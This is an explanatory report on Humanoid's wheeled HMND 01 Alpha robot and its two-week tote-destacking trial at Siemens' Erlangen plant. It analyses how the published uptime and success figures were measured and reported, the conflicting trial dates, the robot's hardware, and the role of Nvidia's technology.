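# The Trial of Humanoid's HMND 01 Robot at Siemens' Erlangen Factory

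## What was tested at Erlangen, by whom and when?

The HMND 01 Alpha, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base, is the first model from Humanoid, a London robotics company. For two weeks it worked in Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, in southern Germany, taking plastic containers off a stack one at a time and setting them on a conveyor for factory workers to collect. Siemens (2026) and Humanoid announced the test on 16 April 2026, the week before the Hannover Messe, a large German industrial trade fair. They presented the test as a milestone in Siemens' partnership with Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips and software, and reported that the robot had met all its targets, including a pace of 60 containers an hour.

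That was the second announcement. On 15 January, Humanoid (2026) had already reported completing a two-week trial at the same factory, with the same task and main results. Humanoid called it a proof of concept, meaning a short, limited trial that tests whether a system can do a job before anyone commits to using it regularly. Neither company gave the trial's dates, and later press accounts disagree about them.

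The machine is humanoid only from the waist up. One German account, heise online's *Siemens tests autonomous humanoid AI robot in Erlangen plant*, calls it "semi-humanoid". Engineers would more often call it a mobile manipulator, a robot with one or more arms on a moving base, and the trade press sometimes insists on that term. In Humanoid's January text, the company's founder, Artem Sokolov, speaks of the potential of "humanoid robots", but The Robot Report's *Humanoid and Siemens proof of concept shows the way to industrial deployments* (2026) has "mobile manipulator robots" in the same sentence. The two-legged HMND 01 Alpha, which Humanoid (2025) unveiled that December, was not part of the Erlangen trial.

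### Who supplied what

Humanoid supplied the robot and KinetIQ, the AI software that runs it. Sokolov founded the company, formally SKL Robotics Ltd, in 2024, after expanding his family's manufacturing business. It has more than 200 engineers and researchers in London, Boston and Vancouver, according to *Humanoid takes seven-month path to HMND 01 Alpha* (Oitzman, 2026). When Humanoid launched the wheeled Alpha in September 2025, it described the robot as primarily a test platform. Industrial customers would try it out, and the company would learn which functions were ready for the market and which needed more work before the next model, the Beta. The Siemens trial fits that plan, as it was an experiment for both Humanoid and Siemens.

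Siemens, a German industrial group with around 318,000 employees, was both host and supplier. It provided the factory and the job, and it sells the automation equipment and software through which a robot can exchange data with conveyors, vehicles and production systems. Its commercial interest in humanoid robots lies largely in selling these products, so it can profit from the spread of such robots whoever makes them. *The Rise of Embodied AI* (2026), a Siemens newsletter for its customer community, lists the Erlangen trial next to a deal with UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer that aims to build more than 10,000 industrial humanoids in 2026 and is adopting Siemens software to design and produce them.

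Nvidia's part in the Erlangen trial was the technology behind the robot. Humanoid uses an Nvidia computer on board and Nvidia simulation software to design the robot and train some of its skills. On 9 January, a week before the first announcement of the Siemens trial, Oitzman described this arrangement as the basis of Humanoid's development work in general. The technology was therefore probably the same in the January and April announcements, although Humanoid's January text about Erlangen does not mention Nvidia and the company became more prominent only in April.

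That prominence stems from a larger agreement. On 6 January, at the CES technology show in Las Vegas, Siemens and NVIDIA (2026) announced that they were expanding a partnership that began in 2022. Nvidia would contribute computing infrastructure, AI models and simulation libraries, and Siemens would commit hundreds of industrial AI specialists, hardware and software. One aim was to build the world's first "fully AI-driven, adaptive manufacturing sites", beginning in 2026 with Erlangen as the blueprint. Software would continuously analyse a digital twin of the factory (a computer model used for planning and testing), try out improvements there, and pass the ones that work on to the shop floor.

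That announcement did not include robots that lift containers. The first joint applications, which Siemens unveiled at Erlangen in October 2026, dealt with quality inspection of circuit boards and with production planning. The robot trial is also unlikely to have come out of the CES agreement, because Humanoid reported it finished nine days after the agreement became public, and preparation must have started well before that. In April Siemens wrote that the test "builds on" the partnership, which is fair if the partnership includes the years of earlier cooperation or Humanoid's separate use of Nvidia's tools.

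### A working plant that is also a showroom

The Erlangen factory dates from 1971 and employs about 1,000 people. It makes drives and frequency converters, the power electronics that regulate the speed of electric motors, for customers ranging from machine-tool builders to battery producers. Maximilian Metzner, who leads electronics manufacturing there, explained at a robotics event at the University of Erlangen why such a plant is hard to automate. According to All About Industries, he said the staff build some products thousands of times a day and others only 50 times a month. The products also differ physically, since a five-kilowatt converter needs different circuit boards, components and heat sinks from a five-megawatt one. A machine dedicated to one product would often stand idle. The building is also a brownfield site, which means it has grown over decades around human workers, with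 little room set aside for new machinery.

Siemens has nonetheless automated much of it. The company says it uses more than 100 AI algorithms across production, logistics, inspection and maintenance. The World Economic Forum named the plant a Digital Lighthouse Factory in 2024. Machine Design's *Factory Tour*, written after a press event that Siemens sponsored, reports the company's estimate that AI, digital twins and robotics have raised productivity at the site by 69% and cut energy use by 42%.

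The factory also serves as "customer zero", a phrase that Stephan Schlauss, the site manager, used in the January announcement. He explained to Machine Design that Siemens uses its automation technology in its own plants before selling it, so that its engineers run into the integration problems first. Siemens then standardises what works at Erlangen for its other factories. In January Schlauss said he hoped to extend the robot technology across the company's factory network in the same way.

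This arrangement suits the trial because Siemens' engineers run a real factory, where colleagues need the containers, and they have reason to find out whether a new machine is any good before they put the company's name behind it. But the plant also receives around 3,000 customer visits a year, so a successful demonstration there is sales material for Siemens. Humanoid, which was looking for its first large customers, had even more to gain from one. All the published results come from these two companies.

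### Taking down a stack

The companies call the job tote-to-conveyor destacking. A tote is a reusable plastic container for carrying parts around factories and warehouses. Totes are usually stacked to save floor space, and destacking means taking them off the stack one by one.

The robot picked up a tote from a storage stack, carried it to a conveyor and put it down at a designated pickup point, where a human operator took over. It repeated this until the stack was gone, handling totes of two sizes. According to heise online, it used a two-finger gripper, the simpler of two options for the end of the arm; the other is a five-fingered hand.

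A person can do this without thinking, but a robot has to adjust because each lift leaves the stack one tote lower and the next grasp at a different height. A robot on wheels, unlike an arm bolted to the floor, also never stops in exactly the same place twice, as Metzner pointed out. It therefore can't rely on a fixed sequence of programmed positions and has to work out each grip from its cameras and other sensors. Siemens sorts possible humanoid jobs into three levels of complexity, and gripping and carrying standard boxes with plenty of space around them still belongs to the lowest. Reaching into shelves or picking single parts out of a bin belongs to the next level, which Metzner thinks no commercial product has reached yet.

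Humanoid and Siemens did not say in their announcements how much the totes weighed, how many made up a stack, how far away the conveyor stood, or who brought the next stack when one ran out. The distance matters because an ordinary fixed robot could have reached both the stack and the conveyor if they were within an arm's length of each other. In that case the wheels added little, whereas a conveyor across an aisle would have required both arms and wheels.

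Factories have several reasons to hand such work to a machine. It is repetitive and physically tiring, since unloading a tall stack by hand means reaching up for the first totes and bending down for the last. A film shot inside the Erlangen plant, which Siemens recommended in its April newsletter, covers the ergonomic case and the choice of this task. Labour shortages are another reason. When it launched the robot, Humanoid cited more than 58,000 unfilled manufacturing vacancies in the United Kingdom and said 26% of European manufacturers named labour shortages as a critical barrier to growth. Humanoid has an interest in quoting such figures, and they don't describe staffing at Erlangen, but Metzner also gave demographic change and global cost pressure as reasons the plant invests heavily in automation. Demand for simple carrying is also broad. In a study by Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute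 for manufacturing research, cited by All About Industries, material transport was the use industry most wanted for humanoids, at 84%, ahead of machine loading at 79%.

Metzner's case for giving the machine a torso and two arms was mostly about risk. "Classic automation is often a final decision," he said, because a company that has installed a permanent robot cell cannot go back to manual work the next day. A robot that stands where a person would, using the same floor and conveyor, can be moved aside when it fails so that a person can take over. In a plant whose products keep changing, that is useful even if the robot is slower than a dedicated machine.

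He also said that an ordinary autonomous vehicle is enough for pure transport, and that a conventional industrial robot is better for a specific job in one spot. In his view, a humanoid upper body is worth using only where a task requires both movement and versatile handling, and even then it makes "no economic sense" to leave such a robot on a single repetitive job for six hours. By that standard, destacking was a sensible first test but would be a poor permanent use of the robot. It would need to do other work in the same shift, such as picking parts from shelves or operating a machine, and the Erlangen trial included neither.

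### From a copy of the workstation to the shop floor

The proof of concept had two phases. In the first, Humanoid's engineers developed the system on their own premises, where they built what the company calls a "physical twin", a replica of the setup at Siemens. There they could repeatedly test and adjust the robot without disrupting production. They also gave demonstrations there. Humanoid did not report how long this phase lasted.

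In the second phase, the robot spent two weeks at Erlangen, where the partners assessed its performance and reliability in the factory itself. This was the most informative part of the trial, because a replica can match a workstation's dimensions much more easily than its everyday conditions, such as changing light, slightly crooked containers or colleagues walking past. However, the robot's makers had already tuned it on a copy of this particular workstation. Two good weeks at Erlangen are therefore evidence about one well-rehearsed task, and only weak evidence of how quickly the same robot could learn a different task or how it would cope with the same one in a factory its engineers had never copied.

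It is uncertain how closely the trial was integrated into the plant's daily work. Both companies wrote of "operations" at the factory, and Humanoid of a "real-world production environment". The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) reported "real production consequences if the robot failed", which may be true, but neither company's announcement supports it. A test in a working hall can involve totes that production is waiting for, or it can run beside the normal flow with a person ready to step in. Metzner's remark about moving the robot aside suggests that Siemens, at least, would have wanted the second option available.

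### One trial, announced twice

Read alone, the April announcement makes the trial seem recent. Siemens wrote that the robot "has been successfully tested", but gave no dates and did not refer to January. This leaves it unclear whether there was a second trial in the spring.

There was almost certainly no second trial. The January and April announcements give the same main figures, but this is limited evidence because most of the figures are thresholds ("above 90 percent", "exceeding 8 hours"), and a second trial against the same targets could have produced the same wording. Descriptions of the testing by Siemens and The Robot Report are better evidence. Siemens published a newsletter on 15 April, the day before the announcement. The only trial with Humanoid it describes is the January one, and it includes the figures Siemens released the next morning. The Robot Report's *Siemens and Humanoid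 test HMND 01 Alpha for logistics tasks* (2026), published on 17 April, connected the announcement to the proof of concept that the companies had "first announced" in January. In June, *Humanoids loading crates and robot dogs sniffing out gas leaks* (2026), a feature from Siemens' Hungarian press office, still referred to a single two-week trial.

All About Industries gives a conflicting date for the two-week test, "spring 2026". That would require a second trial, but the article describes the same task and results as the first. It most likely gives the date of the announcement instead of the date of the test. The timeline on *Bringing AI to the physical world*, a Siemens web page about the Nvidia partnership, also lists the test under April 2026, the month of the press release.

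The Next Web instead says that the trial "ran for two weeks in January 2026", which is barely possible. Humanoid reported the trial as complete on Thursday 15 January. New Year's Day and Epiphany are public holidays in Bavaria, Erlangen's state, so January had only eight ordinary working days before then. For The Next Web to be right, the robot would have had to start work at the factory on or about New Year's Day, and the two companies would have had to evaluate the results and agree on a joint text within hours of the trial's end. Here too, the article probably gives the date of the announcement as the date of the trial.

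That leaves the last months of 2025, which a little other evidence also supports. Humanoid launched the wheeled Alpha on 19 September 2025. Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid, Siemens complete proof of concept to test humanoid robots* dates the robot's trial at Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and vehicle parts, to October. In a press release on 2 January 2026, which appears in Autonomy Global's *UK’s First Humanoid Robot for Industrial Use Makes North American Debut* (2026), Humanoid said it had completed its first proofs of concept with unnamed "global industrial and automotive technology companies". Schaeffler would fit "automotive", and Siemens is an obvious candidate for "industrial". If Siemens was one of them, the work at Erlangen was over before the new year.

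A two-week trial at Erlangen between October and December 2025 fits everything the companies themselves have published, but the dates are not certain. At its September launch, Humanoid already claimed two completed commercial proofs of concept, again for unnamed customers, so the trial could have taken place before then. Oitzman wrote on 9 January that the company's robots were "currently undergoing field tests", with three pilot programmes active, so the trial could also have run into the first days of the year.

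The dating affects how much weight to give the April announcement. If there was only one trial at Erlangen, the claims based on it grew stronger between January and April without new evidence of the robot's abilities there. In January Sokolov said the trial had shown "clear potential for practical deployment". In April he said the partners had "proven that humanoid robots are ready for real-world industrial deployment". Humanoid's January list of results included more than eight hours of uptime and more than 30 minutes of continuous autonomous operation. Siemens' April text repeated the uptime figure but omitted the one for autonomous operation.

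## What do the published figures measure?

Humanoid published six results for the Erlangen trial in January, and all later accounts of the robot's performance there draw on them. The table compares Humanoid's January wording with the wording Siemens used in April and again in its June feature. A dash means Siemens left the result out.

| Result | January | April | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | "a throughput of 60 tote moves per hour" | "a throughput of 60 tote moves per hour" | "autonomously moving 60 crates per hour" |
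| Containers | "two different tote sizes" | – | "two different crate sizes" |
| Unbroken autonomous work | "continuous autonomous task execution for more than 30 minutes" | – | – |
| Time in operation | "uptime exceeding 8 hours" | "uptime exceeding 8 hours" | "daily operating time exceeded 8 hours" |
| Overall success | "overall pick and place success rate", above 90% | – | – |
| Autonomous success | "autonomous pick and place success rate", above 90% | "autonomous pick-and-place success rates above 90 percent" | "fully autonomous grasping and placement tasks", over 90% |

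In January Humanoid called the pace, the two tote sizes, the 30-minute run and the uptime "target metrics", and wrote that the robot had met them in full. It listed the two success rates separately, as further indicators the team had used to judge the trial, and gave no target for them. In April Siemens put the autonomous success rate among the targets, so it is unclear whether the partners fixed 90% in advance or chose it afterwards as a round number just below the result. Both companies also introduced their lists of targets with "included" or "including", so there may have been other targets that they did not publish.

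Most of the figures are thresholds, so a run of "more than 30 minutes" could have lasted 31 minutes or three hours. Five days after the Erlangen announcement, Humanoid (2026) described a test of the same model at Ford's innovation centre in Cologne, and this time gave targets as well as results. The robot ran for an hour without interruption, twice the 30-minute target, and made 83 picks an hour against a target of 50. It achieved 97% reliability in fully autonomous pick-and-place. The Erlangen figure of "more than 30 minutes" is probably the same target restated as a result. Humanoid seems willing to publish its margins when they are wide, so the robot probably beat its Erlangen targets only narrowly, although Siemens may have wanted to keep the exact numbers private.

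### From uptime to "autonomous tote-handling"

Uptime is the time a machine is operating or available for work, which can include pauses, waits for the next stack and periods of human help. A continuous autonomous run is an unbroken period in which the robot does its task without help. Humanoid reported thresholds of eight hours for uptime and 30 minutes for continuous autonomous runs. The Robot Report distinguished between the two measures in January.

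In April Siemens wrote that the robot "autonomously executed tote-handling tasks" and gave the uptime in the next sentence, without the 30-minute figure. Anyone reading only that text could conclude that the robot had worked autonomously for eight hours, and some journalists did. The Next Web reported "over eight hours of autonomous tote-handling at 60 moves per hour", under a headline about an eight-hour factory shift. The business site Verdict wrote of "more than eight hours of continuous operation", although neither company had called the eight hours continuous. heise online also combined throughput with uptime, reporting about 60 moves an hour "during an operating time of eight hours".

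In *Siemens Runs Live Factory Test of Nvidia-Powered Humanoid Robot*, Ticong (2026) was more careful at first, writing that the robot "stayed operational" for more than eight hours. But a paragraph later, the article describes it as moving containers "at a sustained rate over a full working stretch". Neither company has stated how long the robot kept up its pace of 60 containers an hour.

Logistics Manager, a British trade magazine, also changed other figures. It reported "up to 60" moves an hour, which makes the pace a maximum, and called the success rate "accuracy". A robot's accuracy normally means how precisely it positions an object, in this case a tote, and the companies published nothing about that.

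The best indication of what the eight hours were comes from the June feature, which describes them as "daily operating time". The January wording lacks "daily" and could have referred to a single stretch, a typical day or the whole trial. The June phrase rules out the whole trial, which would have meant only 48 minutes on each of ten working days, a poor result that nobody would advertise. The word "daily" is not an accident of translation, since HVG's *Napi 8 órán át pakoltattak óránként 60 ládát gy emberszabású robottal* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the feature, has the equivalent phrase, "napi üzemideje". According to the same report's headline, though, the robot loaded 60 crates an hour for eight hours a day.

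Siemens' Hungarian press office published the feature five months after the first announcement and may have interpreted the figure for itself. The office didn't specify whether the robot exceeded eight hours every day, on average or only on its best day. Most likely, the robot was switched on and available for roughly a working shift each day, and during that time it worked autonomously in stretches, at least one of which lasted more than half an hour.

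The robot's battery life suggests that the eight hours included some breaks. *Alpha Wheeled*, Humanoid's product page for the robot, gives an average run time of four hours. To exceed eight hours, the robot would have needed at least one recharge or battery change, and probably two, unless it drew power from a cable. A comparison table by Oitzman instead lists "8 Hours (Auto-Charging)" for the wheeled version, which may mean a working day with charging stops. If the partners counted charging as uptime, the robot spent only part of that uptime moving totes.

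### What counts as a move?

The pace of 60 moves an hour could rest on 4,800 moves if the partners measured it over ten eight-hour working days, or on as few as 30 if they measured it only during the half-hour autonomous run. The published wording allows either reading.

The published figures don't show whether a failed attempt counts as a move. If each move is one attempt, a 90% success rate allows 48 failures in 480 moves, or one every ten minutes on average. With that many failures, the robot would have delivered 54 totes an hour, or 432 in eight hours.

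Humanoid may instead have counted only completed deliveries. *KinetIQ Ascend*, its technical article about training its robots by trial and error, covers later work on other tasks and defines throughput as the number of objects the robot successfully picked or transferred in an hour. By that definition, 60 moves an hour at a 90% success rate would require about 67 attempts, or one every 54 seconds. This reading is more favourable because the conveyor would have received all 60 totes, but Humanoid has not confirmed that it used this definition at Erlangen.

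The success rate is similarly ambiguous, because it can refer to attempts or to whole tasks. A robot that misses a grasp can still complete the task by trying again. In the later article, Humanoid tracked the two separately. When a robot had to hand an object to a person, for example, the company recorded how often a grasp succeeded and how often the robot completed the handover within 30 seconds.

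Success rates per attempt and per item can differ widely. When a robot fed steel bearing rings to a machine in one test, only 60% of its grasp attempts succeeded before the new training, but Humanoid saw no case in which an operator had to step in, because the robot could try again. Nearly all the totes at Erlangen may have reached the conveyor in the end if "above 90%" refers to attempts. If it refers to totes, up to one in ten may not have arrived, or may have arrived only with help.

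### Overall and autonomous success

Humanoid reported an overall success rate and an autonomous success rate but defined neither. The distinction suggests that people sometimes helped the robot, or at least that the partners had planned for it. If the robot had made every move alone, the two rates would probably have been the same.

The simplest interpretation is that the overall rate counts every tote that reached the conveyor, with or without help, and the autonomous rate counts only those the robot delivered by itself. On this reading, the robot delivered more than nine in ten totes unaided. Humanoid's *KinetIQ*, an overview of the robot's software, makes this plausible. When a movement stalls, the software can retry, change strategy or escalate the problem, and an operator can give a new instruction in ordinary language. However, the overview describes the software in general, and Humanoid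 has not confirmed that anyone intervened at Erlangen or that interventions account for the difference between the two rates.

The autonomous rate could also leave out any tote that a person dealt with. In an invented example, 480 totes come through in a shift, and an operator steers the robot through the 40 most awkward ones. The robot tries the other 440 by itself and delivers 400. Its autonomous success rate is 400 out of 440, or 91%, and its overall rate, including the 40 assisted deliveries, is 440 out of 480, or 92%. Both rates are above 90%, but the robot delivered only 83% of the 480 totes without help.

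The difference between the two rates may not involve human help. "Overall" might mean the combined result for both tote sizes, or for Humanoid's replica and the factory together, although it would then be odd to contrast it with "autonomous". The companies have confirmed none of these readings. Siemens omitted the overall rate from its April announcement, so people who read only that announcement could not tell that there had been two rates.

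### Thirty moves in a row

The success rate and the 30-minute run seem hard to reconcile. At one move a minute, the run contained at least 30 moves. If each has a 90% chance of success, and if one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 30 succeed is 0.9^30, or about 4%. On average the robot would fail three times in half an hour. Small improvements in the success rate change this a great deal:

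| Success rate per move | Average failures in 480 moves | Chance of 30 successes in 30 moves | Chance of 480 successes in 480 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 4% | practically zero |
| 99% | 4.8 | 74% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 97% | 62% |

Some press reports described uptime as autonomous work, and the last column shows why the difference matters. Even with a 99% success rate per move, a robot would have less than one chance in a hundred of completing 480 moves without a failure. To work alone for eight hours, it would need either a much higher success rate than the companies reported or the ability to correct nearly all its own mistakes.

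The robot's ability to retry may also explain the 30-minute run. If it misses a tote but picks it up on the second try, it has failed an attempt but needs no help, so the autonomous run continues. With a 90% chance of success on each attempt, it would deliver 99% of totes within two attempts, which brings the chance of handling 30 in a row to 74%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a robot that misjudges a crooked tote may well misjudge it the same way again, and it may be unable to retrieve one that it has dropped on the floor. Retries also take time, and a rate of one move a minute leaves little time for them.

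The true success rate may also have been well above 90%. To have an even chance of 30 successes in a row without retries, the robot would need to succeed about 97.7% of the time. Humanoid reported a similar rate, 97%, from Ford, which suggests the same model could reach this level, although the Ford task was different. But if the Erlangen rate was that high, it is strange that neither company published it.

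A third possible explanation is that Humanoid reported the best of many runs, which would require neither retries nor a higher success rate. The company reported one run, or at least one minimum length, without stating how many runs the robot attempted. Suppose again that the robot makes 480 attempts in a day and succeeds in 90% of them. The chance that a particular set of 30 attempts all succeed is still only 4%, but the chance of a streak of 30 successes somewhere in the day is roughly 90%. Over two weeks, such a streak would be almost certain. If the team picked out the best run afterwards, we learn little from it beyond the success rate itself. The same result would be much stronger evidence if they had announced in advance which half-hour they would time.

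Failures probably also came in clusters, whereas these calculations treat them as independent. One badly stacked pile or a change in the light could cause several failures in quick succession, with long stretches between clusters. That would make a half-hour without failures more likely at the same average success rate, and the robot's performance would depend on how many awkward stacks it handled during those two weeks.

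### How many attempts?

A percentage also means little without the number of attempts. Suppose the robot succeeded in 28 out of 30 attempts, or 93%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 79% to 98%. Over a shift of 480 moves, those rates would produce roughly 100 failures and nine failures, respectively. In either case, the companies could truthfully report the observed rate as "above 90%". With 448 successes in 480 attempts, the observed rate would still be 93%, but the interval would narrow to 91% to 95%. Since failures probably cluster, the real uncertainty is larger in both examples.

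The companies have not published the number of attempts, and several other figures are missing that a factory would need to judge the result:

- The number of interventions, and how long each one took. A spoken or typed instruction costs an operator a few seconds, but someone who has to walk over and restack the totes loses several minutes.
- The types of failure. A missed grasp costs the robot some time, whereas a dropped tote can damage the parts inside or block the conveyor.
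- The weight of the totes. Humanoid rates the robot for 15 kg, and it handled 8 kg loads at Ford. Empty containers would have been a much easier test.
- The distance between stack and conveyor. One move a minute is slow if they are two metres apart, and considerably better if the robot has to drive 15 metres each way.
- Battery changes and charging time, and whether the partners counted them as uptime.
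- Whether the throughput includes failed moves, and over what period the partners measured it.

Humanoid disclosed a load limit for another trial but not for Erlangen. The Robot Report's *Humanoid completes live HMND PoC with SAP and Martur Fompak* (2026) covers a trial with the software company SAP and the automotive supplier Martur Fompak, in which the robot handled three types of tote with a load limit of 8 kg for both arms together. The report gives no throughput or success rate, so it does not allow a comparison between the two sites.

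### Were the robots "ready"?

In April, Sokolov declared humanoid robots ready for industrial deployment. The evidence from Erlangen at the time was that one robot had met targets that Humanoid and Siemens had set, in a test whose results the two companies also measured and reported. Companies normally run proofs of concept this way, and it doesn't make the figures false. But neither company has explained why 60 moves an hour or half an hour of autonomy would be enough for regular use at Erlangen, so it is hard to judge what meeting those targets shows.

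The targets were reasonable for a proof of concept. They tested whether the robot could do the job at a steady pace and continue for a while without help, and a robot that failed them would not have been worth another trial. The robot's success therefore supports Sokolov's more modest assessment in January, when he saw "clear potential".

Sokolov's April claim may have been about more than Erlangen. In January he made a similar claim about the Ford trial, saying it proved that humanoids were ready for real industrial tasks "not years from now, but today". The Ford figures were better, but the test took place at an innovation centre. Humanoid also limited the 97% figure to "the particular conditions" of that trial, and wrote that the two companies were still exploring how to bring the robots into real production.

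Independent measurements would help, but they are only beginning to appear for humanoid robots. *Entscheidungshilfe für die Industrie* (Scharf, 2026), a June article in the German engineering newspaper *VDI nachrichten*, reported that reliable, comparable figures for these robots had been lacking. Fraunhofer IPA is developing a modular benchmark with six criteria to provide them, and has tried it on the G1, a small two-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. In a laboratory collision test, the force of the G1's arm exceeded the pain threshold. None of the six published results from Erlangen concerns safety, although people were collecting totes from the same conveyor.

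Whether the robot was "ready" also depends on how much supervision is acceptable. With a success rate of 90% per tote, it might still be useful if someone was always nearby. If each of the 48 failures in an eight-hour shift took a minute to fix, that person would spend 48 minutes on them. The interruptions would be a bigger problem than the time spent, because one would come every ten minutes on average and nobody could leave the robot alone for long.

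Humanoid's own standard for regular use is far stricter. In its later article on training, it set a target of 99.9% success at human speed or better for a robot at a workstation. At 60 moves an hour, such a robot would fail about once every 17 hours. Humanoid also wrote that imitating human demonstrations, which was how it had trained its robots to handle objects until then, "cannot carry anyone to industrial deployment". This is hard to reconcile with Sokolov's claim in April, unless by deployment he meant further supervised trials.

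## How is the robot built, and what did Nvidia's technology contribute?

The wheeled HMND 01 Alpha is large for a machine that does work a person could do. Humanoid says it is 220 cm tall and weighs 300 kg, about as much as four adults. It can carry 15 kg, a twentieth of its own weight.

The base has four wheels and moves at up to 7.2 km/h, a fast walking pace, according to Oitzman. Siemens describes it as omnidirectional, meaning that it can move sideways or diagonally as well as forwards. If the robot stops three centimetres too far to the left in front of a stack of totes, it can shift sideways, while a vehicle that steers like a car would have to back away and approach again.

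The robot has a torso, two arms and a head above its base. Without the hands, it has 29 degrees of freedom (joints that can move independently). Humanoid doesn't list them, and the number is slightly puzzling because the company gives the same figure for its two-legged Alpha, which must need a good share of its joints for walking. Humanoid may be counting the wheeled version's driven wheels or a lifting mechanism in its torso.

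At the launch, Humanoid said the arms could reach from the floor up to two metres, and 60 cm deep into a shelf. Sotirios Stasinopoulos, the company's chief product officer, later gave Forbes a height of only 1.5 metres with the arms fully extended, according to Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid AI puts HMND 01 humanoid on wheels for industry*. The two figures may describe different postures. The lower limit matters as much as the upper one for destacking, because the last tote in a stack is on or near the floor.

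The 15 kg limit applies to both arms together, and Humanoid says the robot can lift more when the object is closer to its body. Holding a load closer reduces the torque, or turning force, on the shoulders. A 15 kg tote held 60 cm in front of them exerts a torque of 15 × 9.81 × 0.6, or about 88 newton metres. Each shoulder has to resist half of that, plus the torque from its own arm's weight. At 30 cm, the torque from the tote is half as large.

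The optional five-fingered hand has 12 joints. The gripper the robot used at Erlangen has only one, which is enough to grip a container by its rim or handle and means fewer parts can fail. The gripper also limits how fast the robot can work. Humanoid reports in its software overview that the wheeled robot's grippers normally already close at full speed. If a program speeds up the whole movement, the arm can start to pull away before the jaws have closed.

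The robot can find the next tote using colour cameras in its head, which give a 360-degree view, and two depth sensors, which measure the distance to nearby surfaces. Force and torque sensors can detect when a tote touches the conveyor, even if the tote blocks the view.

The product page lists four hours as the average battery life, but Humanoid promises "up to four hours of uninterrupted operation" on its home page. Four hours can be both the average and the maximum only if every run lasts four hours, so a factory should probably plan for less than that between charges.

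Humanoid's wheeled and two-legged robots are both called HMND 01 Alpha, so their figures are easy to mix up. The figures below come from Humanoid's *Alpha Bipedal*, the wheeled robot's product page, the launch announcements for both robots and Oitzman's comparison.

| | Wheeled Alpha (used at Erlangen) | Two-legged Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 220 cm | 179 cm |
| Weight | 300 kg | 90 kg |
| Joints, without hands | 29 | 29 |
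| Load, both arms together | 15 kg | 15 kg |
| Top speed | 7.2 km/h | 7.2 km/h on the product page, 5.4 km/h in Oitzman's table |
| Battery life | 4 hours on average | 3 hours at launch, 4 hours on the product page |

### Why wheels?

Humanoid puts roughly 90% of its engineering effort into the wheeled robot, according to Humanoid Guide. Stasinopoulos told Forbes that wheels could handle "more than 85 or 90% of the use cases". That is the company's own estimate for the industrial work it wants to sell, but most factory floors are flat, and wheels were enough for the Erlangen task.

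The clearest advantage is stability. Suppose the robot's centre of gravity is 30 cm behind its front wheels, and it holds a 15 kg tote 60 cm in front of them. The tote's tipping effect is 15 × 0.6 = 9 kilogram-metres. The robot's weight resists with 300 × 0.3 = 90 kilogram-metres, ten times as much. The distances are invented, but they illustrate how a heavy base resists tipping. A two-legged robot weighs less and stands on a much smaller area, so it has to keep correcting its balance while it lifts. If it loses power, it falls over, possibly onto someone, whereas a robot on four wheels stays where it is.

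Wheels are also easier to control, since the wheeled robot doesn't need to be trained to stay upright. Humanoid taught the two-legged Alpha to walk using 52.5 million seconds of simulated practice, or about 20 months' worth.

Wheels plausibly use less energy than legs, though the published figures don't demonstrate it. A legged robot uses its motors even to stand still, while a wheeled one can apply a brake. But Humanoid's product pages list the same four-hour battery life for both versions, without giving the size of either battery. Stasinopoulos also said that two-legged machines are not yet robust enough for the 20 hours of work a day that Humanoid is designing for. At four hours per charge, even the wheeled robot would need five full batteries to work that long.

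There is even less evidence on cost. Legs need expensive joints that can carry the whole machine and react quickly enough to stop it from falling, but Humanoid has not published what either version costs to build.

Safety certification gives the company a more immediate commercial reason to use wheels. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) proposed a new standard for robots that balance actively because its standard for driverless trucks excludes them and its standards for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving around. ISO has since produced a committee draft. Stasinopoulos expected rules for two-legged robots in late 2027 or early 2028. Humanoid wants to have a fully certified wheeled product by late 2027, using existing standards for mobile robots and for robot arms that work near people.

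The new standard would also cover a robot that balances on two wheels, because it applies to robots that must actively keep themselves upright. No standard written for machines like the HMND 01 is finished yet. ISO is preparing one for industrial mobile robots without active balancing, but it is still a working draft, one stage behind the standard for robots that balance.

The trade-off is that Humanoid's wheeled robot cannot climb stairs, and probably cannot handle kerbs or rough ground. Wheels can cope with some uneven ground if the designers plan for it: RoboForce, an American maker of four-wheeled robots, advertises its Titan for demanding outdoor sites. RoboForce's chief executive, Leo Ma, told the Washington Post that a humanoid shape makes sense only if it justifies sacrificing other things, and that otherwise "there is a great invention called wheels", as quoted in The Decoder's *'There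 is a great invention called wheels,' says the RoboForce CEO*.

In an interview quoted in Sacra's *Humanoids Reduce Wasted Motion in Factories*, Sankaet Pathak, who runs the legged-robot company Foundation, argued that a wheeled robot takes longer to turn, which slows every cycle in a tight space. At 60 moves an hour, two extra seconds in each direction would take up about 7% of the robot's time. The objection is weaker against an omnidirectional base, which can leave a workstation sideways. The robot's height is a harder objection to answer. Humanoid advertises the robot for environments designed for people, but at 220 cm it is taller than an ordinary interior door, which is about two metres high. Unlike a person, it would need a larger opening, such as a factory gate, or would have to fold down its torso, if it can.

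### Humanoid or mobile manipulator?

Humanoid has the word "humanoid" in its name, and Siemens uses it in its headline. The Robot Report has been more reluctant to use the word, but not consistently. When the robot came out, Wessling (2025) described it there as a "dual-armed mobile manipulator" and discussed it alongside the MC600, a warehouse vehicle with standard robot arms that does not look like a person. In April, The Robot Report called the machine a "wheeled humanoid robot" in its first sentence and a mobile manipulator in the picture caption.

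ISO's draft robotics vocabulary (2025) defines a humanoid robot as one with a "body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human", with a note that moving includes travelling on the lower limbs. The HMND 01 Alpha has a head and arms but no lower limbs, so on a strict reading of the draft it is not a humanoid, though everyday usage is looser. It clearly meets the draft's definition of a mobile manipulator, which matches the usual one.

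"Mobile manipulator" is a fairer description of the HMND 01's hardware than "humanoid robot". Companies could already buy mobile manipulators such as the MC600, so the new part was the software that learns to handle objects, not the wheels and arms. The Erlangen trial did not test walking or balancing, so it does not support Sokolov's claim that "humanoid robots" are ready for industry if that includes robots with legs.

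### Two simulators and a computer

Siemens names three Nvidia products in its April announcement. Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab are software that engineers use before a robot starts work, and Jetson Thor is a computer inside the robot. Humanoid (2025) had described its use of all three in an announcement dated 6 January 2025. The year must be a typo for 2026, since the text mentions the two-legged Alpha and the Schaeffler trial.

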